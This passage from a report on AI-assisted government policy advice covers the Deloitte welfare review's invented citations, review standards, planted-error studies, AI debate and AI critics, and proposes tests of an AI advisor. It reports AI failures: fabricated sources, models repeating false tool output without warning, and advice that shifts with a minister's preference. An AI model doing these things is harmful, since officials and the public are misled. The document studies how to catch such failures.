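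HHS had faced similar complaints before. Techdirt says that the department's 2025 "MAHA" report on Americans' health cited studies that nobody could find, and that AI use was again suspected but not confirmed. It also says that a report to Congress on covid vaccines misdescribed real studies.

### When a finding can survive the loss of its sources

Deloitte said in its corrected report that the changes "in no way impact or affect the substantive content, findings and recommendations". DEWR agreed that the recommendations stood. But Rudge argues in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) that nobody can trust the recommendations because AI did the core analysis.

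Rudge seems to conflate two uses of AI. The tool named in the corrected report analysed computer code with the department's approval, while other tools handled the citations, so the false citations are not direct evidence that the code analysis was wrong.

Deloitte's statement is weak evidence about the findings for a different reason. The firm reached its conclusion before it learned of a serious error and did not change that conclusion afterwards. On 22 August, the day a journalist first raised the matter, Deloitte wrote that the errors were confined to footnotes and the reference list and "in no way" affected the content. Five days later, the journalist asked about the invented court quotation, which was in the main text. Deloitte then carried out what it called an independent review, directed by its own chief risk officer, and rewrote the summary of that case, but it described the effect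 on the report in almost the same words.

Likelihood ratios can show when losing a source matters. Suppose a reader starts undecided about a finding, at odds of 1 to 1. Records from the IT system support the finding with a likelihood ratio of 10, and published research independently supports it with a ratio of 2. Together they raise the odds to 20 to 1. If the research turns out to be invented, the odds fall only to 10 to 1. But if research with a ratio of 10 was the only evidence, losing it takes the odds from 10 to 1 back to 1 to 1, and the reader no longer has a reason to believe the finding, though it may still be true.

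An agency therefore has to examine findings one at a time. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), a shorter companion to the report, drew on interviews, comparisons with other systems and a literature review that cited the invented book. The findings in the two documents relied on each of these sources to very different degrees.

| Point in Deloitte's report | Support apart from the faulty sources | Effect of losing those sources |
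|---|---|---|
| The IT system has undetected defects and poor documentation | Interviews and internal records | Probably small |
| Officials need evidence of a debt before they reduce a payment | Perhaps other law | The point needs a real legal authority |
| The system should have a modular design | Deloitte's technical reasoning | The design may be sensible without the cited article |
| Australia's system is unusual internationally | Research on other countries | Depends on which research is real and what it found |

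The first point is the best supported. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, separately found that some benefit cancellations under the system were unlawful. That finding is reason for concern about the system even without Deloitte's footnotes, but it doesn't confirm each of Deloitte's technical findings.

The international comparison is more open to doubt. It was prominent enough to supply the headline of Brookes's article, *Australia's automated compliance tech a global outlier*. When the department checked the footnotes, it found the cited articles on Denmark and the Netherlands but not the one on Sweden. It didn't record whether the articles it found supported the comparison.

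Deloitte's report cited an article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney, under a false title, to support its recommendation for a modular design. The journalist said in an enquiry that the real article argued against overly restrictive conditions on benefits, which is a different subject. Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic" and replied that separate, flexible components would make complex cases easier to handle individually. That is a reasonable argument for the design, but it is Deloitte's own, and readers of the original report would have thought Carney's research supported it.

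If the findings came first and AI only tidied up the footnotes, as Deloitte could argue, losing the footnotes doesn't weaken the findings, but the original report still made them look better supported than they were. The corrections raise the same concern, because Deloitte replaced all six references to a nonexistent book attributed to Crawford with one real chapter she had co-written, and gave no page numbers. The chapter could support all six statements, but that would be a remarkable coincidence.

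Rudge noticed that the new version sometimes replaced one invented reference with several real ones, and took this as a sign that the original claims had no firm basis. This doesn't necessarily follow, because a well-established claim will have many possible sources. However, someone who searches only for sources that support a finished sentence will often find some even if the sentence is wrong. On a heavily studied subject, such a search may succeed about as often for false claims as for true ones, so its success would be little evidence that the sentence is right. It would be better to look for contrary evidence too, and to let the sentence change.

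Invented sources also give readers reason to doubt the rest of a document. If nobody noticed that a book cited six times didn't exist, perhaps nobody checked the figures carefully either. Deloitte's admission about its review processes applies to the whole report, so the firm needed to show that it had checked the other parts more carefully.

The teen pregnancy notices show that the importance of invented studies can depend on a document's purpose. Congress had reserved three-quarters of the programme's grant money for repeating approaches that rigorous evaluation had proven effective. HHS noted that standards for teaching body literacy barely existed, and without real studies it could hardly justify requiring body literacy in that part of the programme. But Cooper also wrote that HHS was entitled to its own views on teenage pregnancy, and citing invented studies doesn't make a value judgement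 wrong.

South Africa's draft falls somewhere between these cases. Some of its proposals may have rested on real sources, or on political choices that needed no sources. Malatsi still withdrew the whole draft, which was not binding and so was easier to withdraw than a law or a completed review would have been.

### Which failures become public

In these cases, a large consultancy, a government department and a national Cabinet all missed invented sources. The cases can't show how often this happens, because nobody counts the sound documents that officials wrote with AI, or that AI made documents worse on average, since human authors also misquote, cite papers they haven't read and copy each other's mistakes.

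In South Africa and in the teen pregnancy case, people suspected AI mainly because of the false citations. This is reasonable, since false citations are typical of language models, but it biases any tally of AI failures. The tally will include invented articles even if a careless person was responsible for them, and it may leave out a chatbot's bad arguments because they look like ordinary human error.

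Invented citations are also much easier to find than misread ones. A search engine is often enough to expose an invented book, but even specialist physicians who read the cited passages often thought they supported an answer that was wrong. Suppose that 50 documents contain an invented source and 200 others misread a real one. If outsiders catch 80% of the first group and 5% of the second, the public will hear about 40 cases of invention and 10 of misreading, even though misreading is four times as common. These numbers are made up, and we can't work out the real ones from the published cases. The published cases do suggest that the two problems occur together, as in the articles on adult infections and family planning.

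Other failures involve no citations, so even the best citation checker would miss them. Miami Herald (2026) reports that a former employee of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, testified about using ChatGPT to identify humanities grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). He had not defined DEI in his prompts and didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. The results went into a spreadsheet alongside staff recommendations, and the government ended more than 1,400 grants. The method became public only through a lawsuit.

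The documents in the three main cases also had unusually motivated readers. A welfare researcher read the welfare review, journalists read a government's policy on AI, and lawyers read the notices they were challenging in court. Most policy advice goes to a minister in confidence, so readers like these never see it. If a private briefing on free bus travel cites an evaluation that doesn't exist, only the officials who prepared it and the minister who asked for it could notice.

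## Review standards, and how many errors reviewers find

Outsiders seldom see private advice, so an agency depends on its own reviewers to catch invented or misread sources before a minister acts on the advice. The American and British governments wrote rules for such reviewers years before language models could draft a briefing. The rules describe in detail what a reviewer should check, but there is much less evidence on how many errors reviewers find, and most of it comes from medical journals.

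### Three official standards

American intelligence agencies write for readers who usually can't check what they are told. Congress ordered changes to that work in 2004, after the 9/11 attacks and a mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. One result was Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. The director approved the standards again in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*.

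The directive sets nine "tradecraft" standards. Analysts must follow them, and each agency must use them to evaluate a regular selection of its reports. Analysts should describe how good their sources are, separate information from assumptions, consider other explanations, explain any change from an earlier judgement, and name developments that would change their minds.

The directive gives probability words fixed meanings. "Likely", for instance, means a 55% to 80% chance. If an AI advisor followed this scale and called 40 different events likely, roughly 22 to 32 of them should happen, and an agency could count how many did once the dates had passed. The directive also bars analysts from stating a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because likelihood describes the event and confidence describes the evidence. For example, an analyst can be highly confident that a fair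 coin has an even chance of landing heads.

Britain's main guidance is the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), which replaced a 2015 edition. It requires someone independent of the analyst, called the assurer, to check every piece of analysis. The assurer considers both verification (whether the work meets its specification) and validation (whether it suits its purpose). In the bus paper, verification would catch a spreadsheet that added up the fares wrongly, and validation would test whether lost fares were the right measure of cost. Analysts should also log each assumption, how much it matters, how reliable it is and who approved it.

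The UK government's *Quality assuring analysis* applies these checks to any work that takes an input, processes it and produces an output, including rough sums on a napkin. A chatbot's summary of ten studies would meet that definition, although the official who asked for it might not think of it as analysis.

The third standard is the *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005), from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It requires federal agencies to have specialists review important scientific information before publishing it. The reviewers can't have worked on the draft. Stricter rules apply to assessments that could have an impact of more than $500 million in a year, or that are novel, controversial or likely to set a precedent. For these, the agency must give reviewers enough background to understand the data, methods and assumptions, and must answer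 their report in writing. OMB advises agencies to ask reviewers for a general opinion and for answers to specific technical questions, and to keep policy choices out of the review.

The bulletin has large gaps as a standard for policy advice. It covers only what an agency releases to the public, so it doesn't cover a private memo to a cabinet secretary. It also exempts budget information, most regulatory impact analyses (though not the data and models behind them) and information that accompanies routine rules on grants. WHN (2026), an advocacy group, disputed OMB's own compliance in July, arguing that OMB should have sent the factual claims behind one of its rules to independent experts. The US House of Representatives has passed the *Information Quality Assurance Act of 2025*, a bill that would make OMB update its wider guidelines on information quality.

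### What a fluent paper can satisfy

These standards test correctness when they require the reviewer to check the paper against something outside it, such as a source, a dataset or an outcome. Without that check, a reviewer can confirm only that the paper has the expected parts.

| Requirement | A check that tests correctness | What a wrong paper can offer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the quality of sources (ODNI) | Read the sources behind the main judgements | A paragraph that calls the evidence robust |
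| State likelihoods (ODNI) | Compare a run of dated forecasts with what happened | The word "likely" in the right places |
| Analyse alternatives (ODNI) | List the alternatives before reading the paper | Two weak options beside the favourite |
| Log assumptions (Government Analysis Function) | Change an assumption and rerun the calculation | A neat log that leaves out the assumption that matters |
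| Make the work repeatable (Government Analysis Function) | Rebuild the main figure from the original data | A clear description of a method nobody ran |
| Characterise uncertainty (OMB) | Have a specialist trace its effect on the conclusion | A general section on limitations |

Some of the intelligence standards concern presentation more than truth. Analysts should put a clear main message first, show why it matters to the reader and use charts where they help. These practices are useful to a minister when the paper is right, but a wrong paper can follow them just as well. An official could paste the directive into a chatbot and ask for a briefing that complies with it. The briefing would probably look more compliant than most human drafts, but the reviewer would still have to check it against the sources.

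### Rules written for AI

The 2025 edition of the Government Analysis Function's AQuA Book treats AI as a "black box", a model whose workings people can't see or easily explain. It therefore puts more weight on having subject experts check the outputs, ideally against independent reference cases. It also suggests automatic checks for unexpected behaviour and regular reviews of whether the model still performs well.

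This advice is better suited to a model that forecasts hospital admissions every month than to a chatbot that answers one question about bus fares. Much of it concerns how to divide data between training and testing, which a department that rents a finished model can't control. The advice on generative AI is little more than a suggestion that analysts consider comparing outputs with known answers.

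The older rule about independence may be more useful. Suppose an official asks a chatbot for a briefing, reads it carefully and corrects two figures. The AQuA Book classes AI as a kind of model, which makes the chatbot a tool. The official is therefore the analyst rather than the checker, and someone else still has to check the briefing. A department that accepts "human review" by the person who wrote the prompt is skipping the one separation of roles that the book never allows it to waive.

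Departments also remain responsible for work they commission from consultants. The AQuA Book expects the commissioning department to understand the risks in the work, but does not specifically require contractors to disclose their use of AI. The Deloitte case shows how a contract term requiring disclosure could fail, since the false citations came from uses of AI beyond the one the department had approved. A contract would therefore need to make contractors disclose each tool, what it did and who checked the result, and report any changes. A bare statement that "AI was used" would give a reviewer almost no idea where to look, and such labels did not make readers more sceptical in the experiments on persuasion.

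*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) sets out rules specifically for policymaking. CRAFT stands for control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. Under these principles, policymakers should choose their tools deliberately and stay able to do the work without them. They should check a model's output against original sources, and a named person should answer for each decision it contributed to. They should ask which groups and ideas the model has neglected, and look for those elsewhere. They should disclose more when the model contributes substance than when it corrects grammar.

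Rigour tests correctness most directly, and applying it would have exposed the invented sources in the published cases. Fairness could also help catch an omission, since a reviewer who asks whom the bus paper neglects may think of the shift workers. The other three principles mostly determine who is responsible and what the public learns. They matter when something goes wrong, but having a named official take responsibility for a number doesn't make it correct.

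The paper's own disclosure is a fair example of the transparency principle in practice. Fourie and colleagues state that a language model helped collect and synthesise sources, criticised parts of the document, drafted the summary table and helped with the final edit, and that they verified every factual claim. A reviewer who reads this knows to check the sources and the table closely. But the disclosure doesn't include a record of the checks, so readers must trust the people who made them.

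Neither document reports a test of whether its AI rules reduce errors. Fourie and colleagues present principles and reasons for them. The AQuA Book describes good practice in several departments but gives no error rates from before and after they adopted it. The rules may still be useful, since checking a claim against its source can reveal a mistake, but neither document shows how many mistakes a busy official would find by following them.

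### Planted errors in medical papers

Medical journals have used planted errors to measure how many mistakes reviewers find. Researchers deliberately add errors to a paper, then count how many each reviewer reports.

Godlee (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, introduced eight areas of weakness and sent it to 420 reviewers. Some received it without the authors' names, and some had to sign their reports. Reviewers commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses. Neither hiding the names nor requiring signatures made a significant difference to that number, though hiding the names may make a review fairer.

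*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial of reviewer training at the *BMJ*. The researchers randomly assigned 607 reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training. During the study they sent each reviewer the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. Between 418 and 522 reviewers took part for each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about the failings of journal review.

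| Paper | Average number of the nine major errors found | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| First, before training | 2.58 | 29% |
| Second | 2.71 | 30% |
| Third | 3.0 | 33% |

The error reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. It can undermine the whole comparison. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper noticed it, but fewer than 40% of the others did. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about a study's context, which is a bad sign for policy work, where context often decides whether a finding applies.

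Training helped a little on the second paper, where trained reviewers found about three major errors and untrained ones about two, but the benefit was no longer clear six months later. Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. The rejection rate was 92% and 84% in the two trained groups, compared with 76% in the untrained one. Rejection was reasonable because every paper was badly flawed. But since the trial included no sound papers, it can't show whether training made reviewers better at telling good papers from bad or just more likely to reject any paper.

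Later reviews of the research haven't added much. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023) reports, with low confidence, that trained reviewers found 3.25 errors out of nine and untrained ones 2.7. That comparison rests on one trial with 418 reviewers, apparently the *BMJ* trial again, so it isn't independent confirmation. A 2016 meta-analysis, *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, found that training had no effect on the quality of reviewers' reports. In the one trial it covers that measured review time, reviewers took just under two hours with training and slightly less without, so they were not simply skimming.

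Checklists have a mixed record. Cochrane found that emails reminding reviewers to consult a checklist had little or no effect on how completely papers reported their methods. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* found that junior researchers using an online checklist tool spotted inadequate reports of clinical trials better than journals' usual process did. A tool that makes people answer each question may work better than a reminder. Both studies concern missing information, though, and a language model can easily fill every heading on a checklist with something plausible.

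### One error and several reviewers

Reviewers are more likely to reject a paper with nine major errors than a paper with one. A reviewer who finds three of the nine will send the paper back, and the author may find others while revising it. If an AI advisor writes an otherwise sound paper with one decisive mistake, and a reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing it, the paper passes review 70% of the time.

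More reviewers help, at least in principle. If each has the same chance p of finding an error and they work independently, then

chance that at least one of n reviewers finds it = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each reviewer independently has a 30% chance of finding an error, two reviewers would find it 51% of the time, three would find it 66% of the time, and an agency would need nine to pass 95%. The gain from adding reviewers is probably smaller in practice, because some errors are much harder to see than others. Suppose that each reviewer has a 70% chance of finding each of three obvious errors and a 10% chance of finding each of six subtle ones. Each reviewer would still find an average of 2.7 of the nine errors. But three reviewers together would find only about 4.5, compared with 5.9 if all the errors were equally visible, and all three would miss any given subtle error 73% of the time.

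Government reviewers might find more errors than journal reviewers, because they can sometimes ask for the spreadsheet, speak to the drafter and refuse to clear the paper until they get an answer. They might also find fewer, since a generalist in a central ministry will often know less about buses than a *BMJ* reviewer knows about clinical trials. The experiments tested whether reviewers noticed flawed methods, not invented sources, so they don't show how often reviewers look up a reference.

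Despite their age, these studies resemble the problem with AI text in one respect. Godlee inserted errors into a paper that was already good enough to publish, so the reviewers couldn't use clumsy writing as a warning. Someone reading a fluent AI draft with one wrong inference is in much the same position.

### Whether assessors agree

Reviewers who apply an official standard should at least reach similar verdicts on the same paper. *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether they do so with Directive 203. The 15 participants had experience of marking essays, had or were studying for a research degree, and received two hours of training. Over four days, each scored the same 64 short reports on invented intelligence problems, using the scale that ODNI uses for its own evaluations. The researchers left out the standard on changes from earlier judgements because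 there were no earlier reports to compare.

They measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which runs from 0 to 1. It is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between reports, rather than from differences between raters or from chance.

| Number of raters whose scores are averaged | Agreement | Usual description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | Poor |
| 2 | 0.50 | Fair |
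| 3 | 0.61 | Good, barely |
| 15 | 0.90 | Excellent |

The improvement follows largely from averaging. If r is the agreement for one rater, a standard formula predicts the agreement for the average of k raters:

agreement for k raters = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.366, this gives 0.63 for three raters and 0.90 for fifteen, close to what the study found. Averaging cancels out individual raters' quirks, so two panels of fifteen would rank the reports in nearly the same order. But it doesn't remove a quirk that all the raters share, so if all fifteen prefer confident prose, their average will consistently favour it.

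Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three raters. Dropping the standard on charts and other visuals raised agreement among three raters from 0.61 to 0.76, almost as much as doubling the panel would. The raters weren't intelligence officers, who might agree more because of their experience or less because real reports are harder to judge.

The directive's eighth standard is that analysts should make accurate judgements, but its rating scale runs from "unclear" through "conditioned" to "unconditioned". A report got the top mark for a judgement with no conditions attached, whether or not it was right. This partly follows from the directive, where ODNI says that clear judgements allow somebody to assess accuracy later, but that later assessment wasn't part of the score. An AI advisor that stated a wrong conclusion flatly would do better on "accuracy" than one that correctly said the answer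 depended on next year's fares. Scores on this standard also correlated only weakly with the rest of the scale (0.19, compared with 0.53 for clear and logical argument).

Raters complained of "box-ticking". One said the scale rewarded reports for putting information under headings, even if they did it badly. Another noted that a report could score highly for a clear message without answering the question. Raters also thought it unfair that a report lost more marks for explaining a probability wrongly than for not explaining it at all.

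The study didn't check whether the highest-scoring reports reached the right answers. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) complain more broadly that insiders relied on common sense instead of systematically testing whether such standards work. They suggest that some accepted practices may make analysis worse. Both this suggestion and the assumption that the practices improve analysis are hypotheses.

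### Whether these standards are enough for AI text

There is a good case that governments need no new standards. The intelligence rules exist because skilled, well-connected people wrote a persuasive estimate that turned out to be wrong. The requirement to read a source or rebuild a figure applies whoever wrote the text. In the published failures, reviewers mostly hadn't done what the existing rules required, and Deloitte admitted as much. Reviewers could have looked for a book that the welfare review cited six times without a new rule on AI.

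Quality checks also missed errors under the old system, when people wrote the analysis. The Government Analysis Function describes an error in England's school funding allocations for 2024–25 that the education department's quality assurance missed. The department then commissioned and published an independent review, which praised its openness about the mistake.

The first objection is that all three standards assume someone can explain where the paper's claims came from. The AQuA Book's log of assumptions records who made each one and why, and intelligence analysts have to explain the basis for their confidence. A chatbot can also give explanations, but it composes them when an official asks, and they may not describe how it arrived at the original sentence. Questioning the chatbot can also change its answer, as happened in the experiments with pushback. The drafter can supply the missing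 explanation only by doing the analysis themselves.

Another difficulty is that a language model has no reputation to protect. Analysts who know that colleagues will evaluate their reports have this reason to write them carefully, and ODNI uses the evaluations to improve training. An agency can hold the drafter responsible, as the CRAFT principles propose, but a drafter who expects a colleague to check the paper may check it less.

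The standards seem adequate as lists of what to examine, but meeting them is weak evidence that a particular paper is right. Their best requirements apply to AI text with little change. However, an agency that records only whether a review took place does not learn how many errors the reviewer missed. Britain's energy department comes close to measuring this when it trains staff on a model with deliberately planted faults, but the AQuA Book does not report how many of the faults they find.

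Speed may be the hardest problem, because the standards depend on review keeping up with writing. A reviewer with ten hours a week can give five papers two hours each, about what the *BMJ* reviewers spent. If AI lets the same team produce fifteen papers a week, the reviewer can spend 40 minutes on each or leave ten unread. The Government Analysis Function tells departments that run short of time to say so in a statement attached to the work. This is honest, but a minister who reads that nobody has fully checked a paper still has only the paper to go by.

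## How an agency can test an AI advisor

A reviewer who has 40 minutes for a paper may need help. Researchers have tested several kinds of help, including debates between two AIs and a rule that people must record their own answer before seeing the AI's advice. Most participants in these studies were students or members of the public, so the results are only a rough guide to what would help officials.

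### Two AIs on opposite sides

In an AI debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers and a judge chooses between them. The hope is that the debater with the right answer will expose the other's mistakes, a check that a minister doesn't get from reading a single paper.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate between language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story but the judges couldn't. Software marked every quotation that matched the story, and judges knew to trust only those. In a comparison condition, judges questioned a single adviser that argued for the right answer half the time.

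Later experiments used topics closer to public questions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had 68 judges, half of them sceptical of the scientific consensus, assess claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten little-known scientific and technological topics. About half of its judges began with a mistaken general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

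| Experiment | Correct before and after a debate | Correct before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% → 88% | 60% → 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

(The 60% comes from people who saw only the question and the two possible answers.)

Debate beat a single adviser each time, but the largest gain came when a short text contained the answer and software could verify the quotations. In the newest experiment, judges' final accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Judging from the percentages, the groups had about 90 and 80 people, so the final 9-point gap between them could be due to chance.

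The benefit of debate also depended on the judge. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges with mainstream views were 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with a single adviser. For sceptical judges, the advantage was 4.7 points and not statistically significant. The effect varied even more among AI judges. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%.

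The single-adviser results may matter more to government, because most officials have a single adviser. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges who had been right kept their answer only 49% of the time when the adviser wrongly contradicted them, while judges who had been wrong switched 75% of the time when the adviser correctly contradicted them. The adviser had instructions to argue for one side, so these figures are a better guide to advice written to support a decision than to open-ended advice.

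Debate has a weakness in policy work because somebody has to choose the two sides. A debate between free and half-price bus travel might leave out the option of running more buses.

### Explanations of the AI's uncertainty

An advisor could instead explain what makes it unsure. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims, each with an AI verdict, a certainty percentage and two evidence documents. Half the verdicts were wrong. People had to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

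People who also read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty used 32% of the wrong verdicts, compared with 39% for those who read an explanation of the verdict and 36% for those who read neither. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a thesis that reprints the study, reports p = 0.307, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

The explanations made people less likely to open all the evidence. In the group that got no explanation, 83% opened all of it, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that got one. Some people evidently treated the explanation as a substitute for the documents.

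The certainty percentages in the experiment couldn't help people tell right verdicts from wrong ones, because the researchers chose equal numbers of each at both high and low certainty. People still used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones. Before showing an advisor's certainty percentages to anyone, an agency should therefore check whether the advisor is right more often when its stated certainty is higher.

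### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

There is better evidence for recording one's own view before seeing the AI's advice. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) asked trainee teachers to choose a teaching plan and a reason for it in each of twelve classroom scenarios. Half of the AI recommendations matched an expert panel's preferred answer, and the other half contained a plausible mistake.

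When the AI was wrong, trainees who judged before seeing its recommendation gave the right final answer 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the recommendation first. When the AI was right, the figures were 65.2% and 66.2%. Judging first therefore seemed to lose little of the benefit of good advice, although the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate loss.

An earlier experiment shows how the protection can fail. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had 150 people read witness statements and rate a defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. On the case where the AI was wrong, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing its assessment were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first. But the accuracy of those who judged first fell to 43.2% once they saw the assessment. Only 10 of the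 74 people in that group accepted the AI's wrong answer, while 32 ended on "medium", in effect a compromise between the evidence and the AI's mistake.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another failure, in which three methods of making people think before accepting AI advice did not reduce bias among 373 participants making psychiatric violence-risk decisions. An office that adopts the rule should keep the official's first judgement on file, so a later reader can see what the official changed after reading the AI's version and ask why.

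### A second AI as critic

AI critics can find many errors when they work alone. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI systems. The best, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst caught 30. All eleven together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, including a deleted statement that the authors had reported all their measures. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) got a similar result across eight academic fields. The best system caught 71.6% of planted errors, and six models together caught 83.3%.

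Neither experiment established how many of the critics' other complaints were justified. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, or about seven for each planted error it caught. Some of the other comments probably concerned real flaws in the original papers. When Nguyen and colleagues put a system online, users liked its comments 1.44 times as often as they disliked them, and complained mostly about false alarms and trivial points.

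In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals and reached a similar verdict. According to the summary in *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026), AI reviewers noticed problems that people had missed, but their reviews overlapped strongly with one another and were too critical of minor points.

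There is much less evidence on whether a critic improves a person's judgement. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a tiny trial in which four people who relied on the same AI critique rated a paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to establish a pattern, but a shared critique could remove the disagreement that would prompt an agency to look again.

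A critic can also repeat the mistakes in its sources. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, put plausible falsehoods into the material that 14 models received from other software. The models repeated the falsehoods 68% of the time when they came from a web search and 40% when they came from another model's summary. Some models pointed out the conflict while reasoning but still gave the false answer without a warning.

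Telling models to verify such material reduced the problem and mostly preserved accuracy when the material was correct. Of these results, this one comes closest to testing whether it helps to tell an advisor to seek counter-evidence, though it concerns models rather than officials. An official could ask a critic for the best evidence that free travel does not raise attendance, but should treat the reply as a list of leads to check.

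The researchers who studied how GPT-4 responded to doubtful consultants also recommend separate critics. According to Walsh, they advise companies to check facts outside the chat and run "judge agents" alongside the main system. They did not test either measure in their study.

The eight steps below combine these findings with the evidence from earlier sections. The procedure as a whole is untested, and some steps rest on much firmer evidence than others. The example is a transport department that wants to use an AI advisor for papers like the one on free bus travel.

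### Step 1: sort the claims

Assessors label each claim the recommendation depends on as a fact, a source, a causal inference, a forecast or a value judgement. Some sentences need several labels. "Free travel raised attendance elsewhere, so the scheme will pay for itself" contains a causal inference and a forecast, and should cite a source. If two assessors label a few papers separately, their disagreements will show where the categories need clearer rules.

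Dividing a question into parts can help people answer it. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had a model split up the questions it was least confident about and pass the doubtful parts to people. Accuracy rose by 10 to 25 points on three sets of questions, though the samples were small. It didn't rise when the task was detecting deception, apparently because the parts covered what a conversation was about but left out whether somebody was lying.

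Before opening any paper, a specialist should list the options a good paper would cover and the main objections to each, because labels don't show when an option is missing.

### Step 2: use past questions with known answers

The department needs questions whose answers it now knows but that weren't in the model's training data. It can draw them from unpublished evaluations, internal audits and the final costs of schemes that ended after the model was trained. The advisor should get only the documents that an official would have had at the time, with web search off or limited to material published by then. Staff can also ask each question without the documents. If the model still gives the exact final cost, it has probably seen the answer.

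Testing an advisor on familiar material can also make it look more reliable than it is. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, models repeated false summaries of papers more often when the papers were published after the models were trained. An advisor that spots a false claim about a famous study may miss one about an evaluation published last month.

Many policy questions have no agreed answer, which is a serious objection to any answer key. Yan had seven experts assess every scenario separately, then prioritized revising those where agreement was below 80% or an expert saw an equally defensible alternative. The department could do the same, and accept a range of answers where specialists agree on the range.

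The department should keep the remaining disputed questions in a separate group and mark the advisor on whether it reports each dispute fairly. The error rate will then apply only to questions that specialists can settle. Those are probably easier than average, so the department shouldn't quote the rate as if it covered everything the advisor writes.

### Step 3: score persuasiveness and correctness separately

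One group of assessors should resemble the real readers. They get the paper and the usual amount of time, and say whether they would accept the recommendation. A different group gets the answer key and the sources, and checks the claims against them. Neither group knows who or what wrote the paper. The consultants' experiment supports using separate groups, since graders gave wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 higher marks than right ones written without it.

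Assessors should record their scores before they talk to each other. Carro and colleagues combined the separate votes of several human judges and found that accuracy rose from 43.1% before a debate to 62.5% after it. In groups that discussed the question after a debate, the discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

The two sets of scores give the likelihood ratio. Suppose 48 of 60 papers are correct, and readers accept 43 of those and 9 of the 12 wrong ones. The ratio is 0.90 / 0.75, or 1.2. But with only 12 wrong papers, the true acceptance rate for wrong papers could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 91%, which puts the ratio between about 1 and 1.9. A department with an accurate advisor will have even fewer wrong papers, so it may have to make some by altering correct ones.

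### Step 4: include papers written by people

An error rate of 8% might be a reason to reject an advisor or to adopt it, depending on how often officials make serious errors on the same questions. The department should therefore assign questions at random to officials working alone, officials working with the advisor and the advisor working alone. The officials working alone must write new papers for the test. In the Colorado trial, adjudicators without AI also did better than the department's old files, so using those files as the baseline would have overstated the AI's benefit.

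Every paper should use the same template, since headings and formatting can reveal the author. At the end, the department can ask the assessors to guess who wrote each paper. If they guess much better than chance, the comparison wasn't really blind, and the department should treat the persuasiveness scores with caution.

Human-written papers are the most expensive part of the test. If the department can afford only 20, it should spread them over different kinds of question. With 20 papers, it can detect a very large difference in quality but not a small one. It would need more than 400 papers from each source to have a good chance of distinguishing a 5% error rate from a 10% one. Marking individual claims gives more data per paper, but errors in one paper often share a cause, so 20 claims from one paper provide less information than 20 separate papers.

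### Step 5: repeat the question and reverse the preference

The agency should ask the advisor each question several times with no stated preference, several times for a minister who favours free travel and several times for one who opposes it, keeping the facts and documents the same. A separate set of runs should change only the minister's name or party, because the experiments on political sycophancy found that sensitivity to opinions and sensitivity to identity don't always occur together.

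Suppose the advisor recommends free travel in 9 of 10 runs for the supportive minister and in 4 of 10 for the opponent. Even if the minister's preference made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The department should look for the same pattern across 20 or more questions before drawing a conclusion about the advisor in general.

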